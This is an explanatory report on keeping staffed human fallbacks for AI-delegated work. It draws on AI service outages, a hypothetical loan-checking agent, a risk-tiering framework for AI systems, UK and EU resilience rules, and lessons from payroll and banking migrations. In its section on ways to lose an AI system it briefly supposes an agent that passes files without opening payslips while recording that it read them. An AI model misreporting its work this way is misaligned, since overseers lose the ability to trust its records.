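# Keeping Human Workflows Running as a Fallback When Work Is Delegated to AI

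## What a human fallback is and why an organization might need one

A human fallback, or manual fallback, is a way for people to carry on a piece of work, perhaps more slowly or only in part, when the AI system that normally does it is unavailable. Organizations have long had fallbacks for ordinary software. A shop takes cash when its card terminal fails, and a hospital switches to paper forms when its records system is down. These fallbacks work because the staff still do most of the job and the software only helps them. This is no longer true when an AI system does the whole job, and the people who used to do it may eventually leave.

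An organization in this position usually still has the authority to switch off the AI system, but it may have no one ready to take over the work. The former staff may have left, or their accounts on the case-handling software may have lapsed. Those who stayed may not have handled a case in two years, and skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, will have made them slow and unsure. Switching off the system would then stop the work too, and managers who know this will hesitate to do it even when they have good reason to distrust the output.

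Organizations now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so the question has become practical. Agents are programs built around an AI model that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, using tools such as databases and email. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. About two in ten respondents reported scaling coding agents, and nearly a third said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (November 2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents to a survey by the services company Genpact had agents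 in production, but only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently across functions. Both surveys probably lean towards keen adopters. Official figures are much lower, even though they cover AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20 percent of American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same Census survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more.

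Few firms seem to have cut staff because of AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in the year. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, though on average they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. If these reports are accurate, many organizations that use AI still employ the people who did the work before, and can still choose what to do with the human process. But steady headcount doesn't ensure that those people can still do the work, since employees who have moved to other tasks get out of practice.

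### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the best-known AI services, had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, American time. Outages are common, as Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* while the services were still down, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

Claude failed first. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, reports from Anthropic's status page that the company began investigating at 13:26 UTC and closed the case at 16:23. The fault hit the Claude website, the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Grok's users started to report trouble at about 13:45, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms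 hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed at 14:43. OpenAI put in a fix at 15:17, and then a second spell of errors began. Cornelißen notes that some Codex users had to pair their mobile devices again after the outage.

The companies' explanations came late and gave little detail. Cornelißen, writing the next day, found that none of the three had publicly named a cause. The causes Xinhua reports are an "infrastructure issue" at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI, and an outage at SpaceXAI's computing center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners", the other companies that use its machines. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but the apology is a reminder to customers that two AI suppliers with separate contracts and brands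 may depend on the same data center.

The cheapest fallback for a failed AI service is a rival AI service. An organization that has set up accounts with two suppliers can send its work to the second when the first goes down, and it need not keep a single extra person. On 3 September this would have been of little use to anyone whose second supplier was also among the three. People working with coding agents could not switch, Cornelißen points out, because all the obvious alternatives had gone at the same time. (A model running on the organization's own computers would have escaped all three failures.)

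But the disruption lasted hours, and most office work can wait that long. Monitor remarked that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. The episode is good evidence that a second supplier is not a complete answer, but it does little to support keeping a large human staff in reserve, since few organizations would pay salaries all year to avoid a few hours of disruption.

The stronger case for a human fallback comes from longer interruptions that switching suppliers would not fix. An organization may discover that its AI system has been making a certain mistake for weeks, and take it out of service until someone understands why. Silent degradation, in which a system's output gets worse while it keeps responding normally, triggers no alarm and appears on no status page, and a second model may well make the same mistake. A regulator may order a halt. A supplier may withdraw the model the process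 depends on, and the replacement may need months of testing. In each case, the service could be running without technical faults and the organization would still need someone else to do the work.

### A lender with 2,000 files a day

A hypothetical lender checks 2,000 loan files every working day. A checker opens each file, confirms that the documents are complete, compares the stated income with the payslips, and either passes the file or sends it back. Fifty checkers used to do this. Each checked 40 files a day and cost $80,000 a year, for a total of $4 million a year. An AI agent now checks all 2,000 files. About 300 of them are urgent each day, for instance because a buyer will lose a house if the money does not arrive. The other 1,700 can wait a while.

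If this lender's agent had been down for three hours of an eight-hour day, some 750 files would have been late, about 110 of them urgent. Staff could have phoned the customers with the most urgent files, and the agent, which can run after office hours, could probably have cleared the backlog that evening. If the lender instead found the agent misreading a common type of payslip and suspended it for a week, 10,000 files would go unchecked, 1,500 of them urgent. The agent could not clear them until someone repaired it, so whether the lender coped would depend on what it had done with its fifty checkers.

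### Four arrangements that look alike

A manager might say that people are "still involved" in the checking under any of four arrangements. The arrangements differ greatly in cost and in how prepared they leave the lender when the agent stops.

A **parallel run** is a period in which the old and new processes handle the same cases and their results are compared. The fifty checkers go on checking all 2,000 files, the agent checks the same 2,000, and other staff match the two sets of results and look into the differences. The lender does this to find out whether the agent is good enough to take over. As a by-product, the lender also has a complete fallback until the run ends. A parallel run is expensive because the lender pays for both processes and for the comparison. If the old process is manual, staff may also have to enter the same facts in two places, in two forms.

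In a **permanent full duplicate**, fifty people and an agent do the same work, as in a parallel run, but the lender has no plan to stop. It pays the $4 million every year on top of the cost of the agent. In return, it can continue at full volume within minutes of a failure, and if somebody compares the results, it has a continuing check on the agent's quality. That comparison is easy to neglect, and without it the lender gets only readiness, which it could have had for less. Few organizations would choose this arrangement for ordinary files. It is easier to end up with one by accident, when a parallel run starts without an agreed condition for ending it.

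**Standby capacity** means people, tools and access an organization keeps ready to do the work, though the people do not do all of it every day. The lender might move most of its checkers to other jobs but keep a group checking some files by hand each month, with working accounts and an up-to-date manual. When the agent stops, this group takes the urgent files first and the rest wait. Standby capacity costs a fraction of a full duplicate but gives a weaker guarantee, because it covers only part of the volume and its quality depends on practice, which a busy manager can cancel for a month without anyone noticing.

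The fourth arrangement is a **person who approves AI output**. The agent checks the file and recommends a decision, and an employee reads the recommendation and confirms it. The approver may catch an error before it reaches a customer, and the lender can say which employee was responsible for a decision. Many people mean this arrangement when they talk about keeping a human in the loop, and it is easy to mistake for a fallback because a person handles every file.

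The old checkers each handled 40 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Suppose the lender now employs five approvers for the 2,000 daily files. Each handles 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds per file. When the agent stops, the approvers have no recommendations to review and must check the files themselves. Even if they worked as fast as the old checkers, the five of them would finish only 200 files a day, fewer than the 300 urgent ones.

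They may also be unable to reach that speed, or to do the job at all. Confirming a conclusion is easier than reaching one. An approver who joined after the agent arrived may never have worked through a file from the beginning, and may not know where the payslips are or have permission to open them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer or miss what it misses instead of judging independently, makes this worse. An approver who defers to the agent in this way gets little practice in judging files, and approval can become a formality even if the written procedure stays the same.

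Some approvers are former checkers with twenty years of experience, and some of them could take over tomorrow. Those people are a fallback, at least until their skill fades, because they can do the checking themselves, not because they approve the agent's recommendations. The lender can test approvers by giving each one a new file without the agent's recommendation and seeing whether they reach a sound decision in a reasonable time. It then needs to count how many people pass and how many files they could clear in a day.

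### Moving from one process to another

Software projects have terms for how one process takes over from another. The **system of record** is the process whose result counts when the two disagree. At the start of the lender's parallel run, the human process is the system of record, so if a checker rejects a file that the agent has passed, the file stays rejected. **Cutover** is the moment the new process becomes the system of record. From then on the agent's decision stands, though the checkers may keep checking files for some weeks as a precaution. **Rollback** is a return to the old process after cutover.

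A parallel run is one way to make the change. An organization can also switch all at once, stopping the old process on Friday and starting the new one on Monday. This is the cheapest method, and sometimes the only one possible, because some old and new systems cannot run side by side on the same data. But the organization cannot compare results on live cases, and it may have nothing to go back to if the new process fails. In a phased change, the organization hands over one part of the work at a time. The lender might give the agent car loans in March and mortgages in September. In a pilot, one branch changes first and the others wait for its results. An organization can combine these methods, such as by running both processes in parallel inside the pilot branch. Phased changes and pilots also keep some checkers doing real work, but only until the last part is handed over.

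Returning to a human workflow is harder than rolling back software because the workers may no longer be there. An old program can sit unused on a server for a year and, if someone has maintained the machine, start again much as it was. Most of the technical work is copying back the records created since cutover. A lender that returns to human checking has to do this too, so that its checkers can see which files the agent finished and which it left half done, but it also needs the checkers themselves. If it dismissed all fifty in the week of cutover, it can still write a rollback plan, but to carry it out it would have to recruit and train fifty people while unchecked files piled up at 2,000 a day.

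## Deciding which work needs a human fallback

An organization can decide which work needs a human fallback one service at a time. It first lists the AI systems the service depends on, then works out how it could lose each one, looks for anything else that could do the work in the meantime, and only then decides whether to keep people ready. It considers people last because they are usually the most expensive substitute and the hardest to keep prepared.

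The list starts from the service because that is what customers depend on. The hypothetical lender's customers want their loans paid out on time, which requires the agent that checks files and the AI model it calls. It may also depend on a program that turns photographed payslips into text, and on an identity check to which a software supplier added AI last spring without telling anyone. Shelby (2026) warns in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on AI in regulated financial firms, that such lists are often incomplete because AI arrives inside purchased products, or a delivery team builds it into a workflow and nobody records it.

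Firms also know less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only 24 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77 percent for in-house systems, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many firms would therefore need a supplier's help to work out how their own service could fail.

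### Five ways to lose an AI system

Figures on how long each kind of loss lasts are scarce, so any estimate has to come from how the loss arises.

An outage usually lasts hours, as on 3 September 2026, and occasionally days. Everyone notices it, and the supplier has a strong incentive to end it quickly.

A supplier may change a model or withdraw it. Withdrawal is permanent but usually comes with notice, though the notice may be too short. If the supplier gives three months' notice and the lender needs five months to test a replacement, the lender will have no tested model for two months. A change made without notice can be worse than a withdrawal, because the customer goes on using a model it has never tested.

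A legal or security order may come from a regulator, a court or the organization's own security team. It can last weeks or months, and the organization can't set the end date. The order may also cover more than one model. If a regulator objects to how the lender uses AI to check income, switching to another supplier's model will not resolve the objection.

An organization may have to suspend an agent because it misbehaves. A lender might discover, for instance, that its agent has been passing files without opening the payslips, while recording that it had read them. The system still runs, but the lender can no longer rely on it. The suspension might last a few days if the cause is a badly written instruction, or months if the cause is in the model.

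Silent degradation lasts longest because the bad output continues until someone notices, which can take months. The organization stops the system and begins the repair only after that.

### Why silent degradation is the hardest to notice

Shelby gives the example of a model that decides on credit applications at a firm moving into a new group of customers. The model scores every application within its time limit, and every measure of availability looks normal, but its judgments of the new customers get steadily worse because it was trained on the old ones. Engineers call it a grey failure when a component is neither working nor plainly broken. Shelby argues that this becomes the normal kind of failure with AI. In *HAIF*, a proposal for managing teams of people and AI, Bara (2026) similarly points out that the tools software operations teams use monitor uptime and response time, and would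 not show that an AI-written report was factually wrong.

Suppose a large payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, and 5 percent of the lender's applicants submit the new version. The agent now reads gross pay as take-home pay on half of these. That makes 50 wrong files a day out of 2,000, or 1,000 in four weeks. The lender's screens still show 2,000 files processed on time. The customers don't complain, because the mistake helps them get loans. The first sign may come a year later, when some of them fall behind on their payments.

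People could find the mistake sooner by checking a random sample of files by hand, without seeing the agent's result. If they check 20 files a day, the chance that a week's 100 files include at least one of the bad ones is about 92 percent (1 − 0.975^100). Finding one misread payslip gives the lender a reason to look for others, though it doesn't prove a pattern. Shelby also suggests watching for changes in the kind of cases coming in and regularly giving the system cases with known answers. He concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to a supplier, who may change it without notice.

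The lender also has to decide how many mistakes it will accept. Regulators use the term **impact tolerance** for the longest or largest service disruption an organization has decided it can accept. Firms usually set it as a length of time. The lender might decide that an urgent file can wait one working day and any other file ten. By that measure the payslip mistake causes no disruption, because no file is late. Shelby therefore proposes that tolerances cover correctness too. The lender could treat the agent as failed and have people take over if more than 1 percent of the files in a weekly sample are wrong, even if the agent is still running. Without such a threshold, trained checkers could stand ready for the whole four weeks and never be told to start.

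### Shelby's criticality-substitutability matrix

Shelby classifies each AI system by two properties. Criticality, rated high or low, is how much the system contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would hurt that service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without the system, and it has three classes. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if there is no workable alternative, so the firm would lose the service along with the system. The two ratings put the system in one of four tiers.

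| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance from the supplier, plan for exit and continuity, tell the board, and work to make the system replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and test the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it, and watch that it does not spread into critical services |
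| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The table of tiers leaves out degradable systems of low criticality. They seem to belong in Tier 4, since the firm can manage without them and little depends on them.

Shelby works through three invented cases from a British financial firm. In one, an AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and the firm still has a contact center with enough staff to take all of them. The assistant is important but degradable, so it belongs in Tier 2. But managers may see an underused contact center and cut it until it can no longer take the load. The assistant would then drift towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should.

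In another case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flagged suspicious payments with a machine-learning model, and then scraps the rules. No other method remains, and the model is in Tier 1. Shelby suggests that the firm might keep and maintain a set of rules. In the last case, a single supplier's model runs the customer assistant and several internal tools, and reads new customers' documents. Even if no single use is critical, they would all fail together, so the firm should also assess the supplier as a whole.

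The most useful part of the paper is its test for whether a fallback exists. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback counts only if the firm has staffed it, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practice often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has dismantled the manual process, its fallback is "fictional", and the system is irreducible whatever the firm's records show. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators. They say meaningful human control includes the ability to continue the work while the system is unavailable, and the competence and authority to override its decisions.

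The framework is a proposal that nobody has tested in a working organization. Its logic is sound, but its ratings are coarse. Criticality is either high or low, though many kinds of work become critical only after a delay. Each system also gets only one substitutability rating, though the right rating may depend on how the firm lost the system. A system that is substitutable in an outage may be irreducible when every available model makes the same mistake. An organization using the matrix would do better to rate each system separately for each kind of loss.

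Wu and colleagues wrote three questions for deciding how much to delegate, and these also help with the criticality rating. They ask whether a qualified person can see that the output is wrong, whether someone can correct it before it does serious harm, and what follows if the decision is wrong or late. A wrongly passed loan file is easy to correct on the same day, but much harder once the lender has paid out the money.

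### Alternatives to people

A second AI supplier is often enough for an ordinary outage. It also covers the withdrawal of a model if the organization has already tested the replacement on its own cases. But both suppliers may depend on the same data center or cloud company and fail together. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms at once, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The two suppliers' models may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data. And if the fault is in the instructions the lender wrote for its agent, it will carry over to the new supplier.

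A rules engine is a program that applies fixed rules written by people. The lender could use one to confirm that every required document is present and that the stated income is within 5 percent of the figure on a payslip, if the engine has been programmed to read that payslip's layout. It can handle any volume and doesn't depend on an AI supplier, so it would keep working through all five kinds of loss. But it can only handle simple cases, and someone must update its rules when the lending policy or the payslips change.

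Delay does almost no harm when the work can wait. The lender's agent checks 250 files an hour, or 6,000 if it runs day and night. With 2,000 new files arriving each day, it could also check 4,000 old ones, and so clear the 10,000 files from a week's suspension in two and a half days. Fifty human checkers, at 40 files each a day, would only keep up with new files and never clear the backlog. But delay works only if the agent returns to service, and some customers will have lost their house purchase by then.

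The lender could also suspend the service and stop taking applications. This option is available after any kind of loss, and it is the right choice when a wrong decision would do more harm than no decision, but it doesn't help customers whose applications are already in the queue.

| How the AI is lost | Likely length | Second AI supplier | Rules engine | Delay | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
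| Outage | Hours, sometimes days | Works unless both suppliers share the fault | Simple cases | Usually enough | Seldom needed |
| Silent degradation | Months unnoticed, then the time to repair | Works if the second model does not make the same mistake | Simple cases | Work that can wait | Work, once someone has noticed |
| Change or withdrawal of a model | Permanent, with a gap until a replacement is ready | Works if already tested | Simple cases | Short gaps only | Work until the replacement is ready |
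| Legal or security order | Weeks or months | Works only if the order is about one supplier | Simple cases, if the order allows | Seldom enough | Work |
| Discovered misbehavior | Days to months | Works if the cause lies in the model | Simple cases | Work that can wait | Work |

Only people could take on difficult cases after every kind of loss, but the organization needs enough of them to handle the volume. They are most useful when the work is urgent and the interruption is too long to wait out.

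### Work with no manual process to return to

Some work is done at a volume and speed that people can't match. Suppose a bank's AI model screens 5 million card payments a day for fraud. An analyst who needs two minutes per payment can review 240 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need more than 20,000 analysts to replace the model, and customers would not wait at the till for a review. The bank's fallback therefore has to rely mainly on measures other than human review. It could lower spending limits, apply a rules engine to every payment, and hold the 1,000 most suspicious ones each day for five analysts to review. More fraud would get through than usual, and the bank should decide beforehand how much it will accept.

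Work can also outgrow the people who once did it. Suppose fast decisions attract so many customers that the lender's volume triples to 6,000 files a day. Its fifty old checkers, who could handle every file at cutover, could now handle only a third, even if the lender had kept them all.

Other tasks began with the AI system. A company might use a model to check every customer call for signs of a complaint, something no employee did before. If the model stops, the company is back where it started and needs no fallback unless it has come to depend on the results. For example, it may have stopped sending customer surveys because the model seemed to make them unnecessary. Shelby's advice for Tier 3, to watch for low-importance systems spreading into critical services, applies here. For critical systems without a fallback, he recommends an exit plan and software that lets the firm change suppliers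 without rebuilding everything around the model.

### What the rules require

British and European financial rules require firms to keep important services going, but largely let them choose how. In the UK, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, require firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. Firms must also map what each service depends on and show that they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby notes that the transition period ended in 2025 and that the rules cover AI like any other technology. He describes no requirement that the fallback be human. A bank could rely on a second supplier and a rules engine if it could show that these kept the service within tolerance.

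The British Treasury can also designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once, and place some of their services under direct oversight. Shelby expected major AI providers to be among them. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that there were nine by November 2026. They included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are designated.

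The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to manage technology risks, test their resilience, report incidents and oversee their suppliers. Shelby reads it as covering any AI system that supports a financial service. Regulators can directly supervise the most important suppliers, and *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (Reuters, 2025) reports that they named 19. As Shelby describes it, DORA, like the British rules, focuses on keeping the service running and does not prescribe a manual process.

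The EU's AI Act applies beyond finance and focuses more on people's power to stop a system. In the European Commission's published text, Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organizations have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the article's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. Neither article addresses who does the work after the system stops.

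These two articles do not bind anyone yet, because EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The postponement was still a provisional agreement when Shelby wrote, but it is now law. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded its adoption on 29 June 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

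The rules may apply to the lender's agent if it operates in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies someone a loan as a high-risk use. The agent does not score credit, but it can send a file back because the income looks wrong, and the applicant may then lose the loan. The law firm Paul, Weiss's *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026. The lender would be wise to plan as if Article 26 applied, which means preparing for a day when it must itself suspend the agent.

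### Classifying the loan files

The lender's 2,000 daily files belong in more than one tier. The 1,700 that can wait ten working days fit in Tier 4 because they are of low criticality at first and can wait through most interruptions. After a week's suspension, 8,500 of them would be waiting, and the agent could clear them in a little over two days. If the suspension lasted longer than two weeks, the oldest files would pass their ten-day limit and the lender would have to treat them as urgent.

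The 300 urgent files are highly critical, because a customer can lose a house within a day or two. A second supplier would cover an outage, but the lender could not count on it to read the new payslips correctly. If a rules engine could settle a third of the urgent files, 200 would remain, which is the most the five approvers could check in a day, and only if all five were at work and as fast as the old checkers. If the lender's tests show that the approvers can do this, the agent is in Tier 2 for urgent files. If the approvers have only confirmed the agent's recommendations, the agent is probably in Tier 1, even if the continuity plan lists "manual checking by approvers" as the fallback.

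## How parallel runs work in core banking and ERP migrations

Organizations ran old and new processes side by side long before AI, mostly when they replaced large software systems. An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system is a set of programs that handles a company's accounts, purchasing, stock and often its payroll. A core banking system holds a bank's customer accounts and calculates their balances, interest and fees. A mistake in either can affect people's wages or savings within days, so project managers have an established procedure for checking the new system before anyone depends on it. Auditors and regulators have published detailed reports on what happened when organizations cut this procedure short.

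### The steps of a parallel run

A company replacing its payroll software would first freeze the scope of the parallel run. Its managers would list the employees, pay rules and outputs to compare, and postpone every other change they could. A new timesheet introduced in the same month, for example, would be another possible cause of any difference between the two systems. Staff would make changes that can't wait, such as new tax rates, in both systems on the same date and log them.

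Both systems then need the same starting data and the same inputs. Staff copy each employee's pay rate, tax paid so far this year and leave owed into the new system. From then on, every timesheet, sick note and resignation goes into both systems before the same deadline. A program can copy the entries, or clerks can type them twice. Copying takes less work and avoids typing errors, but it doesn't test whether the clerks can enter data in the new system, so it helps to have some of them type entries by hand.

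The old system remains the system of record, and employees receive the pay it calculates. The new system also calculates a complete payroll, but someone has to block its connections to the bank and the tax office, or the company may pay everyone twice. In this arrangement, called **shadow mode**, people record and compare the new system's results but do not act on them.

After each pay run comes **reconciliation**, which means matching the outputs of the two processes case by case and explaining every difference. The company sets a tolerance beforehand, so that nobody spends a morning on a rounding difference of one cent. Staff then sort the larger differences by cause:

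- The old system is wrong. The company owes somebody a correction now, because this is the system that pays people.
- The new system is wrong, and programmers have to repair it.
- The data differ, for instance because someone copied a pay grade incorrectly.
- The timing differs, because a timesheet reached one system before its deadline and the other after it.
- A rule has changed on purpose, and a manager confirms in writing that the new result is the intended one.

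After a fix, staff rerun the same pay period. They also rerun earlier periods that already matched, because fixing one pay rule can break another.

The run should cover a full business cycle. A new payroll system that matches the old one for three ordinary fortnightly pay runs in May has not yet produced a month-end report for the accountants, carried unused leave into a new year or issued annual tax statements. Waiting for a real year-end can extend the run to twelve months. Feeding last December's inputs into the new system and comparing the results with last December's records is quicker, but it tests the system on last year's rules, which may have changed.

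**Exit criteria** are conditions, written in advance, that must be met before a parallel run ends. The payroll company might require two consecutive pay periods in which staff have explained every difference above the tolerance and no known fault in the new system affects anyone's pay. Someone other than the project manager should decide whether the criteria are met, because the project manager is usually under pressure to finish.

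At cutover, the new system starts paying people, and the old one can keep calculating pay for a few more periods so that staff can compare the results. The company states how long rollback will remain possible, who may order it and what would justify it. While clerks keep entering data in both systems, rolling back is fairly simple. Once they stop, the old system misses every new employee and pay rise, and after two months someone would have to enter them all before it could run payroll correctly.

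### A small payroll reconciliation

The figures below are invented. They cover seven employees in one fortnight, with a tolerance of five cents per employee.

| Employee | Old system | New system | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,000.00 | $2,000.00 | $0.00 | None |
| Ben | $2,450.00 | $2,450.02 | +$0.02 | Rounding, within tolerance |
| Chen | $2,310.00 | $2,190.00 | −$120.00 | New system wrong: it left out a night allowance |
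| Dora | $1,980.00 | $2,080.00 | +$100.00 | Old system wrong: it missed a pay rise |
| Eli | $2,600.00 | $2,540.00 | −$60.00 | Timing: his overtime form missed the new system's earlier deadline |
| Farah | $1,750.00 | $1,800.00 | +$50.00 | Data: someone copied the wrong pay grade |
| Gita | $2,200.00 | $2,230.00 | +$30.00 | Rule change: a new weekend rate |
| Total | $15,290.00 | $15,290.02 | +$0.02 | |

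The two systems' totals differ by two cents, but their figures for five of the seven employees differ by $30 or more, so a company that compared only totals would have approved the new system.

The new system is also right about Dora and Gita. If the company had assumed that the old payroll was always correct, its programmers would have changed the new one to match, and it would have underpaid them both. The run doesn't meet the exit criteria because of Chen and Farah. In Eli's case, a manager has to decide whether to move the new deadline or warn employees about it.

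### Queensland Health's payroll in 2010

Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals, switched to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010. Some employees then received the wrong pay and others none. The Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010) describes a payroll that paid 210 million Australian dollars a fortnight to about 78,000 people. It applied 13 awards (legally binding sets of pay conditions), more than 200 allowances and some 24,000 combinations of calculation rules.

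The project was originally due in August 2008, the year the supplier of the old payroll system stopped supporting it, but it fell behind early. Users were supposed to test the new system for 11 weeks from November 2008, but they were still testing in February 2010, in a fourth round, because each round had turned up many defects. The auditors concluded that delays in building the system had harmed the quality of the testing, including the parallel test.

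In July 2009 the testers compared individual pays in the two systems for a 10 percent sample that included every type of employee. This was a reasonable test, but the project made many changes to the system over the next eight months and never compared individual pays again. Two further tests compared only average fortnightly totals. One stage of the testing left a discrepancy of A$1.2 million after adjustments. In the last test, in February 2010, the totals came within A$30,000 of each other, but the test left out casual staff and overtime. Casual staff later reported significant problems with their rosters and pay.

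SAP, which made the new payroll software, had recommended a full parallel pay run. The project board rejected this as too large and complex. That may have been a fair judgment about the work involved, but the auditors found that the board arranged no other form of assurance instead.

The board also loosened the exit criteria, which give little protection if the people who need to finish can rewrite them after seeing the results. The project graded defects from 1 (a "show stopper") to 4 (cosmetic). In July 2009 the board revised the definitions, which moved some major defects into the minor grade. It then decided that the fourth round could pass if there were no grade 1 defects and there was a plan for managing the others. The board believed that a number of the major defects had acceptable workarounds and would not make anyone's pay wrong. But one downgraded defect slowed the rostering program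 and contributed to the delays in the first live pay run.

The old payroll was a poor standard of comparison. In its last eight pay cycles, clerks had to rework the pay of about 20 percent of employees. At that rate, the old system would have produced a wrong result for about 1,560 of the 7,800 people in a 10 percent sample before clerks corrected it. A new system could have matched the old results for these people only by repeating the same errors. Testers could have avoided part of this problem by comparing the new results with the old pays after clerks had corrected them. But the Queensland Audit Office notes that the corrections depended on how each clerk interpreted the awards. For the disputed cases, someone would have had to work out the pay from the text of the award.

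The clerks' corrections were also part of the old process, though no software specification listed them. The project planned a "like for like" replacement of the payroll program, but the department had also relied on manual workarounds and several smaller systems to pay people. The new program had stricter rules. For example, it would not pay an employee whose roster was missing, and it rejected rosters with more hours than the award allowed. Comparing calculated pay in a test would not have shown how many rosters would be missing on a real Sunday night. To find such problems, the auditors recommended testing the whole process, including the people who prepare the data, in conditions like those after the change.

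The department had no plan for what to do after the cutover if people's pay was wrong or did not arrive. For the first pay run, payroll staff did not get exception reports, which list unusual results. They had one week to enter data instead of the usual two, and they were working on unfamiliar screens. The department had also introduced a new fax server and reallocated their duties at the same time. A large backlog built up. Even a crude plan would have helped, such as repeating each permanent employee's previous payment and correcting it later.

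The department then returned to manual work on a large scale. It set up a "Payroll Stabilisation Project" and quickly hired many more payroll staff to deal with the volume. Some of their manual adjustments were wrong too. When an adjustment sat in the backlog, the employee's later pays were also wrong until somebody processed it. By the end of March 2010, barely two weeks into the repair work, the replacement had cost all the agencies involved A$64.5 million. More than A$21 million of this had gone to IBM, the main contractor, under a contract that began at a fixed price of A$6.19 million.

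The auditors advised later projects to keep testing alongside normal operations after the switch, for a number of pay cycles fixed in advance.

### Running two banking cores side by side

Banks often replace a core one product at a time. A bank might open new savings accounts on the new core from January, move its existing savings accounts in spring and its loans in autumn, and leave current accounts until last, because salaries, cards and regular bills all pass through them. Both cores are live in the meantime, but each account is on only one. A routing table lists which core holds each account and directs every payment there. The mobile app collects balances from both cores so customers still see all their accounts on one screen.

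This is a phased change, not a parallel run, because neither core repeats the other's work. The bank would add a parallel run by copying every savings transaction to the new core for, say, two months before the move and comparing balances, interest and fees each night. It would then have two ledgers (full records of money in and out) for the same accounts, and keeping them consistent is hard for several reasons.

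A transaction may reach one core's ledger but not the other's, for example because a connection drops. If the sending program tries again, the ledger that already has the transaction may record it twice. The usual remedy is to have one core record each transaction first, number it and pass it to the second core, which skips any number it already has and reports any gap in the sequence.

The order of transactions matters too. Suppose a customer has $50, and on the same day $100 in wages arrives and $120 in rent goes out. If the wages are processed first, the balance rises to $150 and ends at $30. If the rent is processed first, the account is briefly overdrawn by $70, the bank charges a $10 fee, and the balance ends at $20. If the old and new systems use different orders, their balances will differ by $10, even though both received the same wages and rent payment and did the arithmetic correctly.

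Small differences in calculation can also add up. An account with $1,000 at 2 percent interest earns about 5.48 cents a day. If the old core rounds this to 5 cents every day, the customer receives $1.50 after 30 days. If the new core rounds only at the end of the month, the customer receives $1.64. A tolerance of 20 cents per account would accept this difference, but across a million such accounts the bank would pay an extra $140,000 a month. The bank therefore needs to check the sum of all the differences. It also needs to check individual accounts, because errors can cancel out in a total, as they do in the payroll table.

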